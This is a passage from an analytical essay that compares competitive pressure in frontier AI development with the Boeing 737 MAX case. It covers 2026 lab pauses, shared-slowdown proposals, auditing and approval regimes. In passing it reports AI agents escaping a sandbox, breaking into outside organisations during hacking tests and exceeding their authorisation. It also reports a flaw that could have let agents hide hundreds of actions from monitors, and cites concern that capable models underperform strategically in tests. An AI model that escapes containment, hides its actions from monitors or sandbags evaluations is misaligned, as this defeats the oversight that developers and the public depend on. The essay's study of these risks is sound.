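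The reported explanations are therefore mostly technical, and no rival or deadline appears in them. But misconfiguration, like the missing bolts in the Alaska Airlines accident, is an immediate cause that itself needs explaining. The NTSB went on to ask why nobody had put the bolts back, and blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight. To find out whether competition contributed to the AI incidents, an investigator would have to ask who set up the tests, how much time they had and who checked their work.

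Even Barkett and colleagues, who stress competitive pressure, use the Hugging Face breach to argue for a different mechanism, in which a company can become overconfident after releasing several models without a disaster.

The table shows which of the four links the evidence supports.

| Evidence | Rival's move | Changed decision | Thinner margin | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 clause | Anticipated | Allowed, but no use shown | Possible if OpenAI used the clause | None shown |
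| Anthropic's 2026 revision | Anticipated | Documented, for the written promise | Documented for the promise, not for safeguards in use | None shown |
| Reports of shorter testing | Inferred | Inferred | Reported, but disputable | None shown |
| The 2026 test incidents | Inferred | Inferred | Documented, because containment failed | Documented: intrusions into other organisations |

The policy documents support the first step of the argument and the incidents support the last, but no evidence yet connects them. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 revision does not cover how to configure a hacking test, and the company's explanation of the break-ins does not mention competitors.

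### Pauses and a shelved release

Competition does not always stop AI developers from pausing their work. OpenAI interrupted the training of its best models twice in two months. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. OpenAI's September post, *Path to Astra*, says the company kept on hold until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

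Anthropic also held back that month. In its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its higher-risk training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after the configuration error. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

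These decisions are evidence that a company in a race can stop, but we can learn less from them about how much competitive advantage a company would give up for safety. A model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and customers harmed by it could sue, so OpenAI may have had good commercial reasons to shelve it. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back, so each had less to lose to the other. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. That is plausible, but OpenAI has an interest in saying so if it wants credit for caution.

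How a company restarts also matters. The Comet went back into service after ten weeks, before anyone knew why the first one had broken up. OpenAI knew the immediate cause of its September incident. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It also barred its frontier models from the internet during training. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

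Outside confirmation is more limited. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a pilot review from earlier in the year, in which they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents.

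### Offers to slow down together

On 11 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was reported to have told staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relays the story from Bloomberg. The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down.

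Amodei later summarised the plan in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would then agree on how fast to develop AI. The United States would also seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. According to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman replied that he supported evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but that pacing AI did not mean stopping innovation.

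Altman's remark to his staff is evidence that competition affects the pace of development. If OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals but not alone, it is moving fast partly because they are. Amodei (2026) is more explicit, calling the commercial race to the bottom "very real" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

An agreement to slow down could also suit the companies already ahead, because smaller competitors would have less chance to overtake them. This gives Altman and Amodei a second motive for their offers, though the offers may still be sincere.

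In October, AI developers were still far from agreement. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every leading developer to accept the same one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that a moderate slowdown would be enough. He told Mills that he did not believe anyone could safely scale AI up, and that the top companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve their models.

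In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI said one obstacle is that each company makes safety decisions without knowing its rivals' standards. Neither Airbus nor Boeing can easily see how carefully the other tests, but both must satisfy regulators. OpenAI proposed shared standards as a starting point. It also defended competition, saying it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

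### What Anthropic did alone

Amodei published his second essay the same day. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

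That number suggests Anthropic's normal pace had left a lot undone. It does not show how much risk the company had accepted, since any large software company has a long list of security issues and most of them may be minor.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones. The aim is to stop AI systems from accelerating their own development beyond what people can monitor. Earlier in November, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

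Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry, about four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. The difference may be the closest available measure of how much competition reduces safety, because the same person is describing the same precaution with and without a rule that binds everyone. It is a rough measure at best, partly because it is easier to recommend a long delay than to follow one. Amodei also said that Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

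Anthropic's February policy has a similar gap. It lists Anthropic's plans alongside more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it says the company cannot commit to following on its own. For AI that can automate research, the recommendations include security against even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security but does not guarantee how secure the result will be.

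Amodei argues that competition can also promote safety. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he writes, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. These job candidates are like buyers who prefer tested aircraft. Their influence should be strongest on practices they can see from outside, such as a published policy, and weaker on how an internal test is configured, which they can't see.

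Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, is not persuaded. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff. His main objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build more capable AI, which pushes its rivals to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he thinks the trade-off has been worth it and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not.

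Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier in November at $83 each, and on the day of Amodei's essay they rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85. One morning's movement in a new and volatile stock proves very little, but it does not support the idea that shareholders would immediately punish a company for slowing down.

Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. That decision will be a better test of how it responds to competitive pressure than the original postponement was, particularly if a rival has released a stronger model by then.

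## Whether the aviation precedent carries over to AI

Writers on AI safety were citing the 737 MAX years before OpenAI published its clause about careless rivals. Most use it to warn that competition will push AI companies to take shortcuts. Others treat aviation as an example to follow, because flying has become very safe even though manufacturers and airlines compete hard.

### How AI writers tell the story of the MAX

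*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) says that Boeing made unsafe design choices "to keep pace with its competitors", took shortcuts and pressured inspectors. Boeing did re-engine the 737 because of Airbus, its only serious competitor. But putting new engines on an old aircraft was not unsafe in itself, and the known emails do not show anyone keeping MCAS on a single sensor to save time. Many of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA did report undue pressure, but the agency approved MCAS mainly because its staff did not know how powerful the system had become.

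*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) says that rivalry and time pressure led to MCAS, and that inadequate testing and pilot training led to the crashes. The evidence supports the claim about training, since Boeing employees wrote that they wanted to avoid it. The claim about testing needs qualifying, because a Boeing test pilot had found in 2012 that a slow response to MCAS could be catastrophic, and the company never told the FAA.

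The same paper compares the MAX with two other disasters. Ford planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months while imports were taking a growing share of American car sales, and the car's fuel tank could explode when another vehicle hit it from behind. In Bhopal, India, a Union Carbide subsidiary neglected maintenance and training as its profits fell, and a gas leak in 1984 killed thousands. Bhopal seems more like the struggling airlines in Rose's study, which had more accidents after years of low profits, than like a race. Because all three examples are disasters, they cannot show how often companies under the same pressure stay safe.

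Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) makes two common errors. It says that Boeing "pleaded guilty to fraud", but Boeing had only agreed to plead guilty, and a judge rejected the deal. The court later dismissed the charge, as recorded in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company*. The paper also says that a faulty autopilot caused the crashes, but MCAS was not an autopilot, since it worked only while the pilots were flying by hand.

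The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a page titled *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*. The page argues that companies can cut corners and stay competitive, as Boeing did after the 737 MAX crashes and Volkswagen did after cheating on emissions tests. It questions whether a culture of cutting corners has clearly left either company worse off. Boeing has fallen well behind Airbus since the crashes, but airlines kept ordering from it, so the page is right that a careless company can survive.

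The page also claims that Boeing's management knew about the flaws in MCAS and downplayed them. Employees did plan at a meeting to play the system down, but no senior official attended, and the MAX's chief engineer did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor.

Barkett and colleagues similarly overstate the case when they write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture systematically overrode them under commercial pressure. What happened looks less deliberate in the emails from 2015 and 2016. Engineers asked good questions, and colleagues gave them wrong answers about how the software behaved.

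The MAX has also been presented as a case of normalization of deviance, but it fits that description less well than Challenger does. Shuttle crews came home safely from flight after flight with damaged O-rings, which made the damage seem acceptable. Only one crew is known to have survived a false activation of MCAS before the first MAX crash, and that was just the day before, so Boeing had no time to get used to the fault.

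Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the same drift is happening at AI companies, whose changing policies might also reflect honest learning. They suggest looking at what prompts the changes, since a company that is learning would revise its safety policy in response to new evidence about safety, while one whose standards are drifting would revise it in response to competitors. Anthropic's February 2026 revision would be hard to classify, because the company cited both ambiguous test results and the danger of less careful rivals pressing ahead.

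### A study that found little sign of a race to the bottom

Will Hunt reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a study for a research centre at Berkeley. He interviewed people in aviation and examined how the industry was adopting AI. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), Hunt found little evidence that competitive pressure would overwhelm safety, and some signs of a "gentle race to the top" in safety standards.

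Companies first used AI where a mistake would not bring down an aircraft, such as in planning routes and predicting when parts need maintenance. They were reluctant to let AI control a flight until regulators had set standards for it. Certification also takes so long that companies wait years to earn anything from a new system. Military aviation was even more cautious than civil aviation.

Hunt also found that aviation companies voluntarily invest in testing and are unusually open about their mistakes. This is partly because a crash can frighten passengers away from every airline. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it.

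That episode is mixed evidence for a race to the top. It shows that the industry doesn't want to exploit people's fear of flying. But a manufacturer has less reason to make its aircraft safer than a rival's if it cannot tell customers about the difference. The comparison with the military could also support the opposite conclusion, since military aviation has no commercial rivals and was slower to adopt automation. But military aircraft differ from civilian ones in too many other ways for us to be sure.

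People who work in an industry may also describe it as more careful than it is. The study cites the MAX crashes as a warning about the consequences of failure, but they are also a counterexample to the industry's description of itself as careful. Boeing put MCAS, an automated flight-control system, into service while competing with Airbus, although MCAS followed fixed rules instead of learning from data.

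The study covers companies that use AI under a strict regulator. Its main limitation here is that it omits the companies that build the most capable models, which can release a new one without waiting years for approval. Hunt's findings are therefore better evidence for regulation than for trusting competitors to restrain themselves. His recommendations include common standards across countries and more sharing of information about failures.

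*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes a similar argument about medicines. Drug companies compete intensely to be first, but they rarely race to the bottom on safety because they need approval, fear lawsuits and sell to people who prefer proven treatments. Most AI developers face much weaker versions of these constraints. Approval has limits even for drugs. The same paper describes how the makers of OxyContin learned in clinical trials that it was addictive and still marketed it aggressively.

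### How the two industries differ

The table compares the conditions that affect how much safety a company provides.

| Feature | Large airliners | Frontier AI | Is AI better or worse placed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Two makers | Several leading developers, with others close behind | Worse for agreements, better for customers |
| Prior approval | Required before passengers fly | No general requirement in the United States | Worse |
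| Failure rates | Estimated from parts of known reliability | No agreed measure | Worse for rare disasters |
| Visibility of accidents | A crash is public at once | The company may be the only one to know | Worse |
| Who is harmed | Mostly passengers and crew | Customers, outsiders or, at worst, everyone | Worse |
| Liability | Long established | Unsettled | Worse |
| Grounding | A regulator can order it | Quick for hosted models, impossible for published ones | Mixed |
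| Learning from accidents | Independent investigators publish their findings | Detailed records, but no equivalent investigator | Mixed |

More rivals usually make a race more dangerous, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and slowing down by agreement requires more parties to agree. On the other hand, a business can often switch to another AI model quickly, while an airline that loses faith in Boeing may wait years for an Airbus. Customers could therefore punish a careless AI developer sooner, if they knew it was careless.

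Without a requirement for prior approval, most of an AI company's safety decisions are like Boeing's decision to expand MCAS in that no regulator has to know about them. Safety then depends on the developer's own caution and fear of later consequences, rather than on certification, which covers most of an airliner.

Aircraft engineers can support very low failure estimates because they know how often parts fail and can check that their safeguards are independent. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that machine-learning systems do not divide neatly into parts, which makes it difficult to locate the cause of an error. That also makes it harder to know whether two safeguards are independent. For example, two monitoring systems built on the same model might miss the same dangerous actions, in which case the second would add no protection.

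AI developers do have one advantage, because they can run far more tests than an aircraft maker can fly. If a model behaves safely in a million independent tests, its developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate in those conditions is below about

3 ÷ 1,000,000 = 3 in a million.

At a billion uses a day, a failure rate of up to three in a million would still allow up to 3,000 failures a day. The tests also reveal little about situations they did not include. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect more capable systems to be more likely to underperform strategically, which would make test results less reliable. Testing can therefore give good estimates of common, minor failures, but AI developers cannot yet support a claim that a catastrophe is extremely improbable the way aircraft engineers can.

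Some AI accidents are easy to keep quiet. The tests in which Anthropic's models broke into three organisations dated back to April 2026, but the public did not hear about them until the end of July. An airliner crash would become known much sooner. Customers, insurers and investors can respond only to accidents they know about, so a duty to report serious incidents would matter more for AI than for aviation.

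The people harmed may also have no dealings with the company. Passengers choose to fly, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book objects to comparisons with aviation because AI could do far more harm. It criticises Dario Amodei for likening AI models to cars and aeroplanes in testimony to Congress, even though he puts the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

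Even a much lower estimate would make the risks very different in scale. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a tenth of the world's eight billion people would mean an expected

8 billion × 0.1 × 0.001 = 800,000 deaths.

About 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began, according to Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe the way the FAA measures accident rates, and a sceptic may put it far below one in a thousand. But if the chance is anywhere near these figures, a safety system as good as aviation's would not be good enough. Aviation could improve by learning from accidents that each killed at most a few hundred people.

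Liability is less useful against a global catastrophe because the damage would exceed any company's assets. For smaller accidents, courts have not settled how careful an AI company must be. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude harms from AI altogether, and argue that audits could give insurers enough information to price the risk. Careful developers might then pay lower premiums, which would make safety a commercial advantage.

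A developer can stop a model that runs on its own servers much faster than airlines can ground or repair a fleet. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Publishing weights therefore deserves more scrutiny beforehand than offering the same model only through the developer's servers.

The legal power to withdraw an AI model is less developed than the power to ground an aircraft. The closest equivalent to an FAA directive is in the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which lets the European Commission demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that is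 far more than the $1 million per violation that American law sets for hiding information about an aircraft's flight controls. But such powers may achieve little if officials lack evidence or are reluctant to act, as the FAA's delay in grounding the 737 MAX showed.

AI developers can learn quickly from mistakes if they investigate them properly. A computer can record everything an AI agent does, and developers can often change their software within days, whereas airlines have until October 2029 to fit the improved angle-of-attack system to existing MAXs. The break-ins of 2026 are the kind of near miss that aviation has learned a great deal from.

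AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, which investigates independently of the FAA and the industry and publishes what it finds. Barkett and colleagues recommend creating one, along with an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like aviation's. They also warn that people might be unable to recover from a large enough AI disaster, or to work out what had gone wrong. That is a good reason to investigate small incidents as thoroughly as the NTSB investigated the missing bolts.

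### Who should check an AI company?

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, blame the MAX crashes mainly on the FAA's delegation of its work to Boeing. They say the engineers who acted for the FAA reported directly to the agency until the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program put them under Boeing's management, and that the FAA then checked little of their work. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that one FAA inspector, who supervised nearly 400 people doing manufacturing work for the agency, had reviewed the work of only nine of them in a year.

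This is strong evidence of weak supervision, but the work concerned manufacturing, whereas the MAX's fatal flaw was in its design. The older arrangement had not been reliable either. In 2011 the inspector general found cases in which manufacturers had appointed or kept engineers who had poor records or whom FAA staff had opposed.

Brundage and colleagues conclude from the Boeing 737 MAX case that AI companies need independent auditors. They say that Boeing certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself. That figure is hard to interpret, because the company representatives who do certification work judge whether a design meets the rules rather than approving an aircraft part by part. The international panel that reviewed the MAX also thought that delegating this work to manufacturers could be safe if the regulator stayed involved.

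Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. This would keep the main benefit of delegation, that the people checking the work understand it and can see it early. Unlike Boeing's representatives, these evaluators would work for another organisation, so the AI company's managers could not threaten their pay or put them on a layoff list.

But access would not be enough. Some of Boeing's representatives knew about the alarming simulator test of MCAS, and there is no evidence that any of them told the FAA. An embedded evaluator who made a similar discovery would need the right, and preferably the duty, to report it to someone who could stop the release. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can currently exert substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information.

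One proposal sets out four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the first, which it treats as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception. The proposal calls for the leading companies to reach the second level soon, and describes the third and fourth as not yet feasible.

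The FAA's knowledge of MCAS was close to the first level, because it relied on Boeing's descriptions, which were incomplete and sometimes out of date. An AI auditor at that level could easily make the same mistake. Even the second level might not catch a company determined to hide something, since financial auditors see confidential records and still often miss fraud.

An auditor's independence also depends on who pays it. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, paid its auditor $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An auditor with that much to lose has a strong reason not to upset its client. The problem could be worse in AI, because there are few leading developers, and a specialist auditor that lost one as a client might lose much of its income. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing's settlement let the company choose its own compliance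 consultant, which is not an encouraging precedent.

Clark and Hadfield would let private regulators compete. Governments would license these regulators and set the results they must achieve, and every AI company would have to hire one. Clark worked at OpenAI when they made the proposal and later helped found Anthropic.

They imagine applying this to the MAX, with a safety firm spun out of a manufacturer having to guarantee both that a new aircraft was safe and that typical pilots could learn to fly it within a day. The firm would have had good reason to check how ordinary pilots coped with MCAS, which nobody did before the crashes. But the one-day limit would have preserved the commercial goal that led Boeing's employees to play MCAS down. Because only two companies make large airliners, the firm would also have depended heavily on Boeing.

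Private regulators might even start their own race to the bottom. Clark and Hadfield cite bond rating, where Moody's and S&P dominate. S&P damaged its reputation when it had to withdraw mistaken ratings, then recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Clark and Hadfield conclude that private regulation needs a well-funded government agency that is prepared to take away a private regulator's licence.

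Medical devices offer a more hopeful example. Five countries accept a single private audit of a manufacturer, and officials observe some audits to check the auditors. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth shows that companies will accept such a system if it spares them several separate inspections, but it doesn't show that devices became safer.

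The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 provides for outside auditors but is voluntary. A company that falls behind could therefore choose an undemanding auditor or ignore the findings without breaking the law. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some developers accept rigorous audits, the careful ones will bear the burden while the public remains exposed to risks from the rest. A binding rule would remove the careful developers' disadvantage, at least among companies in the same country.

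### Should AI models need approval, as aircraft do?

Requiring government approval before a company releases a model would bring AI regulation closest to aviation's. Critics object that this would protect established companies, which can more easily afford lawyers and paperwork. Licensing has had that effect elsewhere. Clark and Hadfield describe a 2001 British review which found that lawyers, who regulated themselves, had made rules that hurt competition.

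Aviation also gives some support to the objection, although Boeing's advantage came partly from leniency. Boeing could adapt a design from 1967 and still be held to some of the old standards, while a newcomer with an all-new airliner would have had to meet the current ones throughout.

One reply is to regulate only the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a rule using their definition would exempt most small companies. The developers it covered already spend so much on training that an audit would probably add little to their costs. But a smaller company would come under the rule just as it was becoming a serious competitor, so the objection still partly holds.

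AI regulation would also need a better way than aviation's to handle modified products, because developers update their models often. Requiring full approval for every update would delay safety fixes, but exempting small updates could let their effects build up unnoticed, as happened with the 737.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should write down the assumptions behind their conclusions, and that a conclusion should lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. If the FAA had approved MCAS on the written assumption that it could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees, the approval would have lapsed when Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

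Critics also doubt that anyone understands AI well enough to set a standard. Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2021 that safety methods for machinery had not carried over well to software, and they expected methods for ordinary software to carry over poorly to machine learning. Approval based on the wrong tests could be worse than none, because people would trust it. The Comet's cabin burst even though it had exceeded the British strength requirement and passed a fatigue test.

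A regulator does not have to set a pass mark, however. Clark and Hadfield describe management-based regulation, in which a company must identify the risks it creates, write a plan to control them and face a penalty for not following it. Barkett and colleagues recommend releasing AI systems in stages. Each stage would require positive evidence of safety, and someone outside the chain of command for the release would have the power to stop it. Either approach could work without an agreed failure rate, and officials could make the requirements stricter as they learned more.

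Both approaches would still need outsiders who can judge whether a plan is good. Barkett and colleagues argue that expertise in frontier AI accumulates mainly at the companies that build it, and that outsiders are falling further behind. The FAA had the same problem on a smaller scale, with too few specialists to notice what was missing from Boeing's account of MCAS. Governments will struggle to match AI companies' salaries, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision.

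Approval at release would also have come too late to prevent the 2026 break-ins, which happened during testing. In aviation, even a prototype airliner needs the FAA's permission before its first test flight, so there is a precedent for licensing the riskiest AI tests.
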